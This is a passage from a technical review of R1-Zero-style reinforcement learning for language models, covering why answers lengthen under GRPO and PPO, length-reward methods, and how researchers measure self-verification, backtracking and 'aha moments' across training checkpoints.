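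Smoothing, which replaces each point on a curve with an average over nearby steps, also affects how sudden a change looks. Xie and colleagues averaged over 50 steps in their comparison of algorithms. If they smoothed their word counts the same way, a one-step jump would be spread over 50 steps, which is less than 3% of an 1,800-step chart. A large, lasting jump would still be visible, but a short spike could vanish. Noise is a bigger concern, because using 8 puzzles per step instead of 128 problems makes the random variation from the choice of problems about four times as large. A modest bend like the one near step 680 would then be much harder to see.

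### What a small run can show about a large one

Mistral-Small-24B went from almost no verification to frequent verification when trained on about 8,000 problems, so such a rise doesn't require R1-Zero's size or its private training data. Logic-RL's model became much better at its puzzles without any visible jump, which shows that training can succeed without a sudden change.

Small runs are much weaker evidence that a change did not happen in a large one. In R1-Zero, the word "wait" spiked only after step 8,000, when the model had produced about 4 million rollouts. Logic-RL's word counts end after 1,800 steps with 8 puzzles each, and a run that short could end long before a change like the one DeepSeek plotted. Small models may also be unable to use longer reasoning. In SimpleRL-Zoo, DeepSeek-Math-7B's score on a set of 500 competition problems rose from 19% to 40%, but the model still solved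 under 1% of AIME problems on average.

Not all of these replications were small. Open-Reasoner-Zero trained a 32-billion-parameter model for about 1,200 steps, which Hu and colleagues present as a tenth of what DeepSeek needed on the same base model. Each step used 8,192 rollouts, for a total of nearly 10 million, almost twice as many as R1-Zero. The two runs are also closer in scale than their parameter counts suggest, because R1-Zero uses only a small part of its parameters for each token. Open-Reasoner-Zero is therefore a better guide than Logic-RL to how R1-Zero might have behaved, though Logic-RL is more useful for studying the first few hundred thousand rollouts.

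The main advantage of the small runs is that they are cheap. Most of the papers give no total cost, although Zhou and colleagues report using only four graphics processors. The $202,000 that DeepSeek estimated for R1-Zero would pay for more than 6,000 runs at *TinyZero*'s stated cost. A university group could afford to train the same model with 20 seeds, save copies every few steps, and check whether a jump recurs and, if so, whether it comes at the same point.

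## Why do answers grow longer during training?

Answers grew longer in R1-Zero and in most of the replications, although the reward depended mainly on the final answer. The growth may have been a sign that models were learning to reflect, but answers can also lengthen because of how the training software weights them or because someone raised the token limit. These causes differ in whether the extra text is useful and whether they could make length rise suddenly.

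### How GRPO weights long wrong answers

The standard version of GRPO divides each rollout's contribution to the update by its length. Without clipping and the KL penalty, the objective for one group is

$$J_{\text{GRPO}} = \frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G}\frac{A_i}{T_i}\sum_{t=1}^{T_i}\rho_{i,t}$$

where T_i is the number of tokens in rollout i and ρ_{i,t} is the ratio of token t's new probability to its old one. Each token therefore has a weight of A_i / T_i, leaving aside the factor 1/G.

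In the earlier example, 2 of 8 rollouts were correct and each wrong one had an advantage of −0.58. A wrong answer of 100 tokens gets −0.0058 per token, while one of 1,000 tokens gets −0.00058, so the update discourages each token in the longer answer only a tenth as strongly. For correct answers, the advantage of +1.73 becomes +0.0173 per token at 100 tokens and +0.00173 at 1,000, which favors short correct answers. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) pointed out this bias in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* and argued that it artificially lengthens answers, especially wrong ones.

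They found the same division by length in five open-source implementations of PPO, including Open-Reasoner-Zero's, although PPO's formula doesn't contain it. They suspect programmers carried it over from pretraining, where the software averages over a fixed number of tokens and the division is harmless.

Their corrected version, Dr. GRPO (short for "GRPO Done Right"), drops both the division by length and the division by the standard deviation:

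$$J_{\text{Dr. GRPO}} = \frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G}\bigl(r_i-\operatorname{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)\bigr)\sum_{t=1}^{T_i}\rho_{i,t}$$

Each token of a wrong answer in the example gets −0.25, whether the answer has 100 tokens or 1,000. In practice, the software then divides the sum by a constant, such as the token limit. Dropping the standard deviation removes the extra weight that GRPO gives to problems the model almost always or almost never solves.

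Liu, Chen and colleagues trained the Qwen2.5-1.5B base model on competition mathematics with GRPO and with Dr. GRPO. At first, reward and length rose together under both methods. When the reward began to level off, answers kept getting longer under GRPO, while Dr. GRPO limited their length. On five benchmarks, wrong answers were much shorter with Dr. GRPO, and accuracy was about the same. The researchers saw a similar difference in a Llama model with extra pretraining on mathematics, where GRPO raised accuracy and length together. Someone looking only at the GRPO run could have concluded that the Llama model was learning to reason at length.

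The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of length normalization, because Dr. GRPO also removes division by the standard deviation of the rewards. That division changes how much hard problems count, and hard problems tend to have longer answers, so removing it could explain some of the difference in length.

### Does the bias explain the growth?

Other researchers dispute how the bias works and how much it matters. Fatemi, Rafiee and colleagues (2025), in *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning*, object that a longer answer has more tokens to add up, so the sum grows along with the divisor. They attribute the effect to the token that ends the answer. The update makes the model less likely to stop at that point if the answer is wrong and more likely if it is right. The two explanations are compatible because GRPO also divides the final token's contribution by the answer's length, so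 the update discourages stopping ten times as strongly after a wrong answer of 100 tokens as after one of 1,000.

However, the advantages in a group always sum to zero, which limits how much dividing by length affects average length. Suppose half of the correct answers and half of the wrong ones in the example have 100 tokens, and the rest have 1,000. Among the short answers, one correct answer contributes +0.0173 per token and three wrong ones contribute about −0.0058 each, so the contributions cancel, as they do among the long answers. To a first approximation, dividing by length changes average length only if length is related to correctness.

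Liu, Yin and colleagues (2026) similarly conclude in *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* that GRPO's length bias is not very significant, because the contributions of right and wrong answers roughly balance. They found a bigger effect in GSPO, a variant that clips whole answers instead of single tokens. GSPO's clipping discards more wrong answers than right ones, so the update mostly reinforces right answers, and dividing by length favors the short ones. When they trained the same image-and-text model with each method and changed nothing else, its answers grew longer under GRPO and shorter under GSPO. Multiplying each answer's contribution by its length, which cancels the division, made answers lengthen faster.

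Removing the division by length slowed growth in one set of experiments and sped it up in another. The direction of the effect seems to depend on the balance of right and wrong answers that remain after clipping. Averaging over all the tokens in a group, as DAPO does, also introduces a bias, because the balance between right and wrong answers then depends on their average lengths, according to *Balanced Aggregation* (2026).

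The reward and the data can outweigh the bias. In *Reinforcement Learning with Evolving Rubrics as Rewards for Audio Reasoning* (2026), a model trained with ordinary GRPO to answer questions about audio gradually shortened its answers to almost nothing. Liu, Yin and colleagues saw answers get shorter when they trained with GSPO on a broad set of questions about images and diagrams, but answers grew longer when they added harder mathematics problems.

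The length bias alone doesn't easily explain why R1-Zero's own answers grew longer. Liu, Chen and colleagues gave 500 mathematics questions to both DeepSeek-V3-Base and R1-Zero. Among answers that didn't hit the token limit, the average correct answer grew from 621 characters to 4,965 and the average wrong answer from 1,039 to 8,206. Both became about eight times as long, whereas the bias should have lengthened wrong answers more than right ones. The comparison is imperfect because R1-Zero solved most of the problems that the base model had failed, so the two sets of wrong answers come from different problems. A model also can't reliably predict, while it is writing, that its answer will be wrong, so a habit of writing more could spread from wrong answers to right ones.

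DeepSeek's software may not have divided by answer length in this run. The objective in *DeepSeek-R1* treats each answer as a whole and does not divide by length.

### When longer attempts succeed more often

Even an update rule with no length bias will lengthen answers if longer attempts at a problem succeed more often, because reinforcing correct answers also reinforces their length. *How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning* (Tsilivis, Malach and colleagues, 2025) analyzes this effect in a simple task. The model sees a string of numbers, each +1 or −1, and must give their product. Some training examples give the product immediately, and others build it up one factor at a time.

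Neural networks quickly learn to calculate the product step by step, but they would need an impractical number of examples to learn to give it in a single step. If a share p of the training examples are long, the pretrained model writes a long, correct answer with probability p. Otherwise it guesses and is right half the time, so its overall accuracy is (1 + p)/2.

The simplest method they analyze is STaR (Self-Taught Reasoner), which keeps the model's correct answers and trains on them. All the long answers pass this filter, but only half of the short ones do. If p_n is the share of long answers after n rounds, the next share is

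$$p_{n+1} = \frac{p_n}{p_n + (1-p_n)/2} = \frac{2p_n}{1+p_n}$$

The odds of a long answer, p/(1 − p), therefore double every round. In general, each round multiplies the odds by the success rate of long answers divided by that of short ones. If long and short answers succeed equally often, this process does not make answers longer.

The same growth can look gradual or sudden depending on how researchers sample the answers. Many tests use greedy decoding, in which the software always takes the most likely next token. Tsilivis and colleagues show that greedy answers in this task stay short until p, the share of long answers, passes 1/3, and then become long. If 1% of answers are long at the start, the share is about 24% after five rounds and 39% after six. In that sixth round, accuracy on answers sampled at temperature 1 rises only from 62% to 70%, but greedy accuracy jumps from 50%, which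 is chance, to 100%. For a string of 50 numbers, the greedy answer also grows from one step to 50.

In the experiments with 50 numbers and 25% long examples, greedy accuracy rose from chance to 100% soon after reinforcement learning began, with STaR, GRPO and the older method REINFORCE alike. Some runs were unstable, mainly those using STaR at high temperatures. If the switch from pretraining to reinforcement learning came too early, answers could grow longer without the model learning the task.

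They also tested a more realistic case, fine-tuning a 3-billion-parameter Llama base model on grade-school math problems, only 5% of which came with written reasoning. GRPO then quickly lengthened the model's answers and raised its accuracy to that of a model fine-tuned on reasoning for every problem. Length and accuracy kept rising, and the later answers no longer resembled the fine-tuning examples. The researchers suspect that the model was by then drawing on its pretraining.

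Reinforcement learning amplified long solutions that were already in the training text. When these were too rare for the model to learn, reinforcement learning had nothing to amplify. In the hardest multiplication task, which used seven-digit numbers and included reasoning in 10% of examples, the model didn't learn the long method with any of three random seeds, and reinforcement learning couldn't succeed.

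This theory is weak when applied to R1-Zero because it assumes that longer answers succeed more often. Wrong answers tend to be longer. Fatemi and colleagues measured answer lengths on 500 competition problems for R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a small model that DeepSeek fine-tuned on R1's outputs. Its correct answers averaged 3,518 tokens and its wrong ones 11,519. But these averages combine easy and hard problems, and hard problems both require more work and lead to more failures. Selection acts on different attempts at the same problem, where the longer attempt may still be more likely to be correct.

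### PPO on problems the model never solves

PPO can lengthen answers even when none of them is correct. Unlike GRPO, it can learn from a group of wrong answers because it compares each reward with the value model's prediction. PPO then passes the final reward back through the answer, shrinking it at each token by a factor called λ. When λ is 0.95, a common value, a token 100 positions before the end receives about 0.6% of the final reward.

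The signal therefore adds up to about 1/(1 − λ) times its value at the last token, or 20 times, regardless of how long the answer is. Software that averages over the answer divides this total by the length. If the final signal is −0.5, the average penalty per token is about 0.1 for a 100-token answer and 0.01 for a 1,000-token one. Fatemi and colleagues conclude that PPO favors longer answers when the reward is negative and shorter ones when it is positive. Setting λ to 1 removes this dependence on length, but errors in the value model's predictions then add more noise as answers get longer.

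To test the idea, Fatemi and colleagues trained R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B with PPO on four olympiad problems that it never solved. Every answer earned −0.5, and the answers grew longer. There were no correct answers to reinforce, so selection for success can't explain the growth. They also point to the loss, the quantity that training minimizes, which fell as length rose. This is weaker evidence, because averaging a fixed penalty over more tokens lowers the loss whatever made the answers longer. Their argument also assumes that the value model hasn't yet learned to expect failure, since the signal disappears once it has.

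With GRPO, the model's answers to unsolved problems shrank to fewer than 80 tokens. The researchers think the KL penalty caused this, since it was the only part of the objective still active. *On the Emergence of Thinking in LLMs I* (2025) describes a similar effect in PPO, where a KL penalty on every token lowers the total reward of long answers. The paper's method adds a reward for length to compensate.

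Fatemi and colleagues also trained the same model on solvable problems, using three sets of four AIME problems that it initially solved 16% to 38% of the time. Answers became shorter instead, and accuracy rose, in every set with both PPO and GRPO. They suggest that long answers first appear as a side effect of frequent failure, and that training then reinforces those that happen to be correct. This process could have lengthened answers in runs like Open-Reasoner-Zero, which used PPO on problems of varying difficulty.

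### Limits that cut answers off

Training under a token limit gradually discourages long answers because unfinished ones count as wrong. Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2025) used this effect in *Learn to Reason Efficiently with Adaptive Length-based Reward Shaping*, training R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B with a limit of 8,192 tokens. The limit cut off more than 45% of the model's answers at first, and still more than 10% after 200 rounds of sampling. Training shortened its average answer on four mathematics benchmarks from 10,177 tokens to 2,915, while average accuracy fell only from 56.9% to 55.3%.

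The limit hurt performance more on hard problems. Over 75% of the original model's AIME answers exceeded 8,192 tokens, compared with 15% on an easier benchmark, and training under the limit cut its AIME accuracy from 28.9% to 24.8%. With a limit of 4,096 tokens, accuracy fell to 19.2%.

Raising a limit has the opposite effect, as in R1-Zero at step 8,200.

### How much of the length is necessary?

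If long answers were essential for accuracy, rewarding short ones should make models less accurate. Liu, Zhou and colleagues tested this by adding a bonus of 0.5 to the usual reward of 1 when a correct answer was within a target length. A version called LASER-D set separate targets for easy, medium and hard problems and adjusted them during training. Another version, LASER-DE, also reduced the penalty for wrong answers that exceeded the target, so that the model could keep exploring problems it hadn't solved.

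| Model and training | AIME 2024 accuracy | AIME 2024 tokens | Average accuracy, four benchmarks | Average tokens, four benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B, original | 28.9% | 15,956 | 56.9% | 10,177 |
| 1.5B, LASER-D, minimum target 4,096 | 34.2% | 5,750 | 60.3% | 3,520 |
| 1.5B, LASER-DE, minimum target 2,048 | 31.5% | 5,263 | 59.3% | 3,092 |
| 7B, original | 53.1% | 13,414 | 73.3% | 8,213 |
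| 7B, LASER-D | 58.3% | 5,379 | 75.4% | 3,315 |
| 32B, original | 71.7% | 10,335 | 81.0% | 6,941 |
| 32B, LASER-DE | 70.8% | 6,785 | 79.8% | 4,313 |

All the models in the table are versions of Qwen that DeepSeek had fine-tuned on R1's outputs. The two smaller ones became more accurate while using less than half as many tokens. The largest lost about a point of accuracy.

As LASER-DE shortened the 1.5B model's AIME answers, backtracking also fell from over 30% of the reasoning behaviors that GPT-4.1-mini identified to just above 10%, while the shares of verification and of trying cases one by one stayed about the same. The answers were only a third as long by the end, so the number of backtracks per answer presumably fell even more. Yet with the same minimum target, the model's AIME accuracy rose from 28.9% to 31.5%. Much of the original backtracking was apparently unnecessary, as in one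 example where the original model repeatedly rechecked its answer to 1 + 1.

The gains in accuracy are less certain than the savings in length. The models were also trained further on about 40,000 competition problems, and no run used the same problems without the length reward. The AIME has only 30 problems, so the rise from 28.9% to 31.5% amounts to less than one problem. Fatemi and colleagues got similar savings by training the 1.5B model with PPO on just eight problems, without a reward for brevity. Its AIME answers shrank from 12,104 tokens to 6,752, and accuracy fell from 32.5% to 30.0%.

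Pushing too hard for short answers can lower accuracy. When Liu, Zhou and colleagues rewarded answers for being shorter than others in their group, total reward rose early in training while accuracy fell.

All of these experiments started from models that already reasoned at length. They show that a trained model can drop much of its text, but a base model might still need a long-winded phase to discover which steps work.

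### Which causes could produce a sudden rise?

Raising the token limit or switching to harder problems can lengthen answers within a single round of sampling. Researchers can usually confirm or rule out these causes by checking the training settings. A surge in length can also be a sign that a run is about to collapse.

The biases in GRPO and PPO should lengthen answers gradually. They act from the first update, and their push toward longer answers should fade over time because the penalty per token on wrong answers weakens as answers grow. They would produce a sudden rise in length only alongside another change, such as a jump in the share of problems the model fails.

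Selection can make answer length appear to jump even when the training settings stay the same. Under greedy decoding, length can jump once the tokens that lead to long answers become the most likely ones, although the average length of sampled answers would rise more smoothly. Even that average can seem to rise suddenly when long answers go from rare to common, as in the earlier backtracking example.

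Selection therefore explains the acceleration near step 680 in Open-Reasoner-Zero better than a length bias does. The division by length was in the code from the beginning, so it can't account for the timing. Researchers could test the selection explanation by sorting the saved rollouts for each problem into short and long attempts and comparing their success rates before step 680. If long attempts were no more successful than short ones, selection would be ruled out too.

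## How are self-verification and backtracking measured, and do they help?

Selecting for successful attempts can make checking and backtracking more common only if attempts that include them succeed more often. To test this, researchers must first detect these behaviors in thousands of long answers. They have used four methods: counting reflection markers, having another language model label the answers, inserting an error to see whether the model reacts, and following one problem across checkpoints (saved copies of a model from different points in training).

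### Counting reflection markers

Counting reflective words takes little effort and is easy to repeat, but the result depends on which words are counted. *Inherited, Not Invented* (Kou, Hou and colleagues, 2026) compared several measures on OLMo-3, an open model family for which the Allen Institute for AI published checkpoints from throughout training. In RL-Zero, a zero-RL run on mathematics with the 7-billion-parameter model, the rate of DeepSeek's ten reflective words rose from 13.7 to 25.8 per 1,000 tokens (1.9 times the starting rate), while "wait" alone rose from 4.9 to 12.4 (2.5 times).

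Sampling settings can affect the counts more than the choice of word list does. Those counts used a temperature of 1. At 0.6, the base model wrote "wait" 5.1 times per 1,000 tokens and the final checkpoint 76.5 times, a fifteenfold rise. Part of the final checkpoint's count may come from answers that had started repeating themselves, since about 29% of its answers hit the length limit, compared with 18% for the base model.

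A rising count of "wait" doesn't show that the model is still using the word for the same purpose. Kou and colleagues looked at one problem that the base model, a middle checkpoint and the final checkpoint all solved. "Wait" appeared 10, 16 and 36 times in the three answers, although the last was only 28% longer than the first. The base model used it to question a result ("Wait, is that correct?"). The final checkpoint also used it to restate values that were already right ("Wait, 2 is 2/1.").

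Word counts can also be far too low. In SimpleRL-Zoo, GPT-4o's labels showed verification and backtracking rising to about half of Mistral-Small-24B's answers. When Kou and colleagues sampled the released model, they found "wait" only 7 times in 1.5 million tokens, and the few genuine uses came after the final answer. Either the model checks its work using other words or GPT-4o overcounted, and a word count can't show which.

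### Labels from another language model

In SimpleRL-Zoo, Zeng and colleagues used GPT-4o to look for four behaviors in the models' answers (verification, backtracking, setting subgoals and enumerating cases) and reported the share of answers that contained each. A language model used this way, usually called a judge, can recognize a correction that isn't introduced by a word like "wait" and ignore a "wait" that isn't followed by any checking or correction.

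A judge can distort the measured trend if its mistakes change over training. Overcounting by the same amount at every checkpoint doesn't affect the trend, but if the judge overcounts mainly in the base model's answers, which tend to be messier, a real increase can look like a decline.

Kou and colleagues found such a case when they audited 60 sentences from the base model and a late RL-Zero checkpoint. (Their main text calls it the last checkpoint, and their appendix calls it step 1,900.) The question was whether each sentence revised something, for example by changing a stated value or restarting a derivation. Ten annotators with PhD-level training labeled the sentences without knowing which checkpoint had written them, and agreed on each label through discussion. The sample deliberately included sentences with and without markers, so the researchers weighted the results to estimate how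 common revisions were overall:

| Source of the labels | Revisions, base model | Revisions, late checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| Human consensus | 1.3% | 15.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 26.0% | 12.9% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 1.5% | 12.9% |

Qwen2.5-7B's labels show revisions falling by half, while the human labels show them rising. Yet the model agreed with the humans fairly well on individual sentences, with a kappa of 0.64 (0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement), compared with 0.71 for gpt-oss-20b. A single agreement score therefore can't show that a judge will measure a trend reliably.

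With only 60 sentences, the audit provides much stronger evidence that the judge was bad than of how much revision grew. The human figure of 15.9% has a 95% interval of 4.4% to 36.0%. Because the annotators settled their labels together, the audit also doesn't show how often they would have disagreed working alone. GPT-4o is stronger than Qwen2.5-7B, so SimpleRL-Zoo's labels may well be sound, but confirming that would require human labels from both the start and the end of its runs.

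### Injecting an error

An experiment can avoid using judges by controlling where the errors are. For each problem, Kou and colleagues took the correct opening of a solution and made a copy with one arithmetic error. The model continued both versions, and software recorded whether a marker appeared within two sentences. The hit rate (HR) is the share of openings with an error that were followed by a marker, and the false-alarm rate (FA) is the same share for correct openings.

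Both rates go up if a model simply writes "wait" more often. Signal detection theory, a statistical framework for evaluating detectors, separates how well a detector tells two cases apart from how readily it responds:

$$d' = z(\text{HR}) - z(\text{FA}) \qquad\qquad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\,\bigl[z(\text{HR}) + z(\text{FA})\bigr]$$

The function z converts a rate into a position on the standard normal curve: 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 16% becomes about −1. Sensitivity, d', is 0 when the marker is equally common with and without an error, and grows as the difference between the two rates increases. The criterion, c, is 0 when misses are as common as false alarms, positive when the model uses the marker sparingly, and negative when the model uses it freely.

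For "wait" in OLMo-3, the results were:

| Checkpoint | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | z(HR) | z(FA) | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 47.1% | 19.9% | −0.073 | −0.845 | 0.77 | 0.46 |
| End of RL-Zero | 73.7% | 25.4% | 0.634 | −0.662 | 1.29 | 0.01 |

For the base model, d' is −0.073 + 0.845 = 0.77 and the criterion c is (0.073 + 0.845)/2 = 0.46. After training, the rounded rates give a d' of 1.30, though the paper reports 1.29, and c is (0.662 − 0.634)/2 = 0.01.

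The model became better at reacting to errors and more ready to write "wait" in general. If only the criterion had changed, with d' still at 0.77, the hit rate would have risen to about 65% and the false-alarm rate to about 35%. If only d' had changed, hits would have risen to about 57% and false alarms would have dropped to about 13%. The actual false-alarm rate rose slightly because the model's greater readiness to write "wait" raised it more than better discrimination lowered it.

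Although "wait" is a better sign of a mistake after training, it is still weak evidence of one. If 1 step in 20 contained an error, about 87% of the trained model's "waits" would follow correct steps at its measured rates, compared with 89% for the base model. A model can therefore be good at detecting errors and still reflect mostly on correct steps.

The gain in sensitivity also appeared mainly in RL-Zero. Kou and colleagues ran the test with a longer list of markers on two OLMo-3 models that had supervised fine-tuning before reinforcement learning. With this list, d' rose from 0.57 to 1.09 in RL-Zero but only from 0.82 to 1.02 in the 7-billion-parameter model, and it fell from 0.97 to 0.86 in the 32-billion-parameter model. Each result comes from a single training run, so some of the difference could be chance.

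The test's injected errors are all arithmetic slips, and a model's own mistakes, such as choosing the wrong method, may be harder to notice. The test also checks only whether the model writes a marker, so it counts a success even if the model then repeats the error, and it doesn't count corrections made without a marker.

In a related experiment, the researchers inserted "Wait," after a correct step to see whether the word itself caused a revision. Qwen2.5-7B, acting as the judge, labeled 20.8% of the final RL-Zero checkpoint's continuations as revisions, compared with 5.5% after the neutral word "Next,". For the base model, the figures were 11.7% and 5.0%. But when human annotators checked 40 of the continuations, the judge had caught only about 27% of the revisions they found. A rule-based search for changed values showed no effect, but a second model confirmed only 5 of 50 changes that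 the search had flagged. Neither scoring method was reliable, so the experiment is inconclusive.

### Following one problem across checkpoints

Markers and labels describe single answers, but an "aha moment" is supposed to be a change over training. In *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models*, d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro (2026) set out a definition that takes account of the model's history with each problem. They first defined a reasoning shift as a point in an answer where the model drops one strategy for another. A problem has an "aha" event at a given checkpoint if three conditions hold:

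1. At every earlier checkpoint, the model's success rate on the problem was below a threshold δ₁.
2. At every earlier checkpoint, the share of answers with a shift was below a threshold δ₂.
3. At this checkpoint, answers with a shift are correct more often than all answers to the problem, by a margin of more than δ₃.

The researchers trained Qwen2.5-1.5B with GRPO separately on mathematics, cryptic crossword clues and Rush Hour, a puzzle in which the player slides vehicles around a crowded grid to free one car. They also trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1-8B on mathematics. They sampled eight answers to every test problem at each checkpoint and each of four temperatures, using 20 checkpoints for the small model and ten for the larger models. This produced 1,043,200 answers, though a quarter came from temperature 0, where the eight answers to a problem should be nearly identical.

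Software first searched each answer for cue words, and answers without any counted as having no shift. GPT-4o then labeled the remaining answers. On the mathematics problems, its labels agreed with the majority vote of human raters with a kappa of 0.79.

| Model and task | Answers with a shift | Accuracy without a shift | Accuracy with a shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, crosswords | 1.2% | 9.6% | 20.1% |
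| Qwen2.5-1.5B, mathematics | 2.7% | 32.7% | 14.4% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, Rush Hour | 14.3% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, mathematics | 1.5% | 66.1% | 28.2% |
| Llama 3.1-8B, mathematics | 5.0% | 45.7% | 28.2% |

Overall, 6.3% of answers had a shift, and accuracy was 6.6% with a shift and 29.0% without one. These pooled figures exaggerate the contrast because Rush Hour supplied about 70% of the shifts, and the model solved almost none of those puzzles whether it changed strategy or not. The mathematics results are more informative, and in all three models, mathematics answers with a shift were much less accurate than those without one.

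Shifts didn't become more frequent as training went on, and they weren't reliably helpful at any stage. Events that met the full definition were rarer still. A conference poster by d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro reports that, for Qwen2.5-1.5B at temperature 0.7, 0.45% of problem-checkpoint pairs qualified under the strictest thresholds, which allowed no earlier successes or shifts. Under the loosest, which allowed up to 2 in 8 of each, 2.80% qualified.

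Small samples distort these figures in both directions. Any positive margin satisfied the third condition, so one lucky answer with a shift could be enough. But the strictest version also makes late events less likely to qualify, because a problem qualifies at the last of 20 checkpoints only if none of its 152 earlier samples was correct. If the model has a steady 1% chance of solving the problem per sample, the chance that all 152 fail is only about 22%.

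The study is better evidence about small training runs than about R1-Zero. The 1.5-billion-parameter model's accuracy on mathematics rose only from 31% to 35%, so an "aha" event would have little improvement to explain. The starting model may also have had few shifts to reinforce. Kou and colleagues tested a GRPO-trained Qwen2.5-1.5B that appears to come from this project, and found that the model almost never wrote "wait" before or after training.

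To check larger models, d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro also sampled DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-4o. They found shifts in 0.4–0.6% of DeepSeek-R1's answers and 2.2–3.0% of GPT-4o's, and the shifts did not systematically improve accuracy. Because DeepSeek-R1 was trained on reasoning chains selected for reflection, its low rate suggests that the detector counts only complete changes of strategy, not ordinary checking.

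### Are reflective answers worse because the problems are harder?

Reflection didn't necessarily mean higher accuracy in R1-Zero's own answers either. Liu, Chen and colleagues found this on the 500 mathematics questions they had used to compare answer lengths, even though R1-Zero reflected more often than its base model.

Reflective answers could look worse just because hard problems prompt more of them, the same distortion as with answer length. To control for this, d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro compared answers to the same problem, using a regression that gives each problem its own baseline. For Qwen2.5-1.5B on mathematics, the accuracy gap between answers with and without a shift shrank from 11.8 percentage points to 6.2 at temperature 0.7, and from 18.4 points to 8.3 with all four temperatures included.

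Difficulty therefore explains about half of the gap. The rest doesn't prove that shifts do harm, because attempts at the same problem also differ. An attempt that has already gone wrong is more likely to produce a contradiction that prompts a change of strategy, and it might have failed even without the shift.

The model was also less sure of some answers than others, as measured by average token entropy. Among the 20% of mathematics answers with the highest entropy, shifted answers were 7.4 points less accurate than unshifted ones, compared with 22.9 points less in the other 80%. After adjusting for the problem, entropy and training step, the difference in the high-entropy group was too small to distinguish from zero. The crossword results are hard to use because the paper gives two conflicting comparisons of all 83,200 answers, with shifted answers 10.5 points more accurate in one and 6.2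 points less accurate in the other.

Forcing a model to reconsider makes it possible to test the effect of reconsidering without relying on which answers happen to contain shifts. d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro generated an answer, then queried the model again with an added line such as "Wait, something is not right, we need to reconsider." Accuracy rose from 32.2% to 40.6% on mathematics, by less than half a percentage point on crosswords, and hardly at all on Rush Hour. They report larger gains on high-entropy answers, so uncertainty could be used to decide when to ask for a second attempt.

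The mathematics gain came from 50,574 wrong answers that became right and 23,500 right answers that became wrong. The two numbers would have been about equal if the second attempt had been an independent draw, so the added line helped. But it changed about 23% of the wrong answers to right and about 23% of the right answers to wrong, so the model gained because it had started with twice as many wrong answers as right ones. At the same rates, a model that started with 66% accuracy would lose about 7 percentage points. It therefore makes sense to ask for reconsideration only when the model is uncertain, since those answers are more likely to be wrong.

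The experiment shows that a second pass can help, but it doesn't show that spontaneous reflection helps. Separating the effect of the warning from the effect of trying again would also require a version with a neutral added line.

### First answers and final answers

Comparing answers within a single response removes differences between problems and between attempts. In *First Try Matters*, Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025) located every point in a chain of thought where the model reached a candidate answer. They treated everything after the first such point as reflection, so the change in accuracy from the first candidate to the last measures what reflection added.

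They applied this to eight reasoning models, with 7 to 685 billion parameters, on five sets of mathematics problems. A language model (gpt-oss-120b) found the candidate answers, and a program scored them. Finding candidate answers is easier than deciding whether a sentence is a genuine revision, and human reviewers accepted 94% of 426 candidates from a sample of 100 chains.

More than 90% of reflections repeated the previous answer, whether it was right or wrong. In most cases, less than 2% of reflections changed a wrong answer to a right one. Reflection used between 17% and 48% of the tokens and raised accuracy by 1.4 to 3.5 percentage points, depending on the model.

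A gain of a few points can still matter when most first answers are right. Kang and colleagues stopped Qwen3-8B as soon as a small detector model identified a candidate answer. This cut token use by 30% and lowered average accuracy from 84.7% to 80.9%. Letting the model continue thus eliminated about a fifth of the errors, although detector mistakes may explain some of the difference. Stopping early lowered accuracy by 5.8 points on the 2025 AIME, compared with 3.0 on an easier benchmark.

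Problem difficulty made reflection look worse when it was measured by strategy shifts, but it would have the opposite effect here. These models gave more candidate answers on easy problems than on hard ones, where they took longer to reach the first. Simply comparing responses with many and few candidate answers would therefore make reflection look better than it is.

Kang and colleagues compared two models before and after reinforcement learning. Both had already learned to reason at length through fine-tuning. In the 7-billion-parameter model, reinforcement learning raised the accuracy of first answers by 7.7 points and the contribution of reflection by 0.1 points. In the 32-billion-parameter model, the gains were 4.6 and 0.3 points.

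Reflection may still be useful as training material. The researchers fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama 3.1-8B-Instruct on correct chains cut off after the first, second and up to the sixth candidate answer. Each version of the data had 28 million tokens, so the version with the most reflection covered only about half as many problems as the version with the least. Models trained on it were still about 4 points more accurate on average, and nearly all of that gain (3.75 points) was in first answers. The researchers suggest that the longer chains exposed the models to several ways of solving each problem.

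In another experiment, training directly on examples of successful correction did not improve self-correction. The share of training problems whose reasoning chains included a successful correction was varied from 0% to 100%, but the chance that a wrong candidate answer would be followed immediately by a right one stayed between about 4% and 6%, with no upward trend.

These results cover only what happens after a model reaches an answer. If it backtracks from a false step before answering, Kang and colleagues count the whole passage as part of the first try. Some of the improvement in first answers could therefore come from better checking during the solution, where OLMo-3 became more sensitive to injected errors. Running the injected-error test on the two models before and after reinforcement learning would show whether it does.

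## Did the base model already verify and backtrack?

If reinforcement learning only makes checking and backtracking more common, a base model's answers should already contain some of both. Researchers have looked for these behaviors in finished base models and in checkpoints from partway through pretraining. They have also taught the behaviors to a model that lacked them, to see whether it then gained more from RLVR.

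### Sampling base models

In February 2025, a few weeks after DeepSeek's preprint, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) published *There May Not be Aha Moment in R1-Zero-like Training*, a pilot study known as Oat-Zero that tested base models from Alibaba, DeepSeek, Microsoft and Meta. Each model answered 500 MATH problems eight times at each of ten temperatures, giving 40,000 answers per model. The researchers searched the answers for phrases such as "recheck" and "let's try again". They left out "wait" because it can appear without genuine reflection.

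Liu and colleagues found such phrases in every model family except Llama, and concluded that the "aha moment" appears at "epoch 0", before any training. The Qwen2.5 models used the phrases most, and the phrases became more common at higher temperatures. Liu and colleagues later found in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* that Llama models often write "think again", so the exception for Llama may have depended on the choice of phrases.

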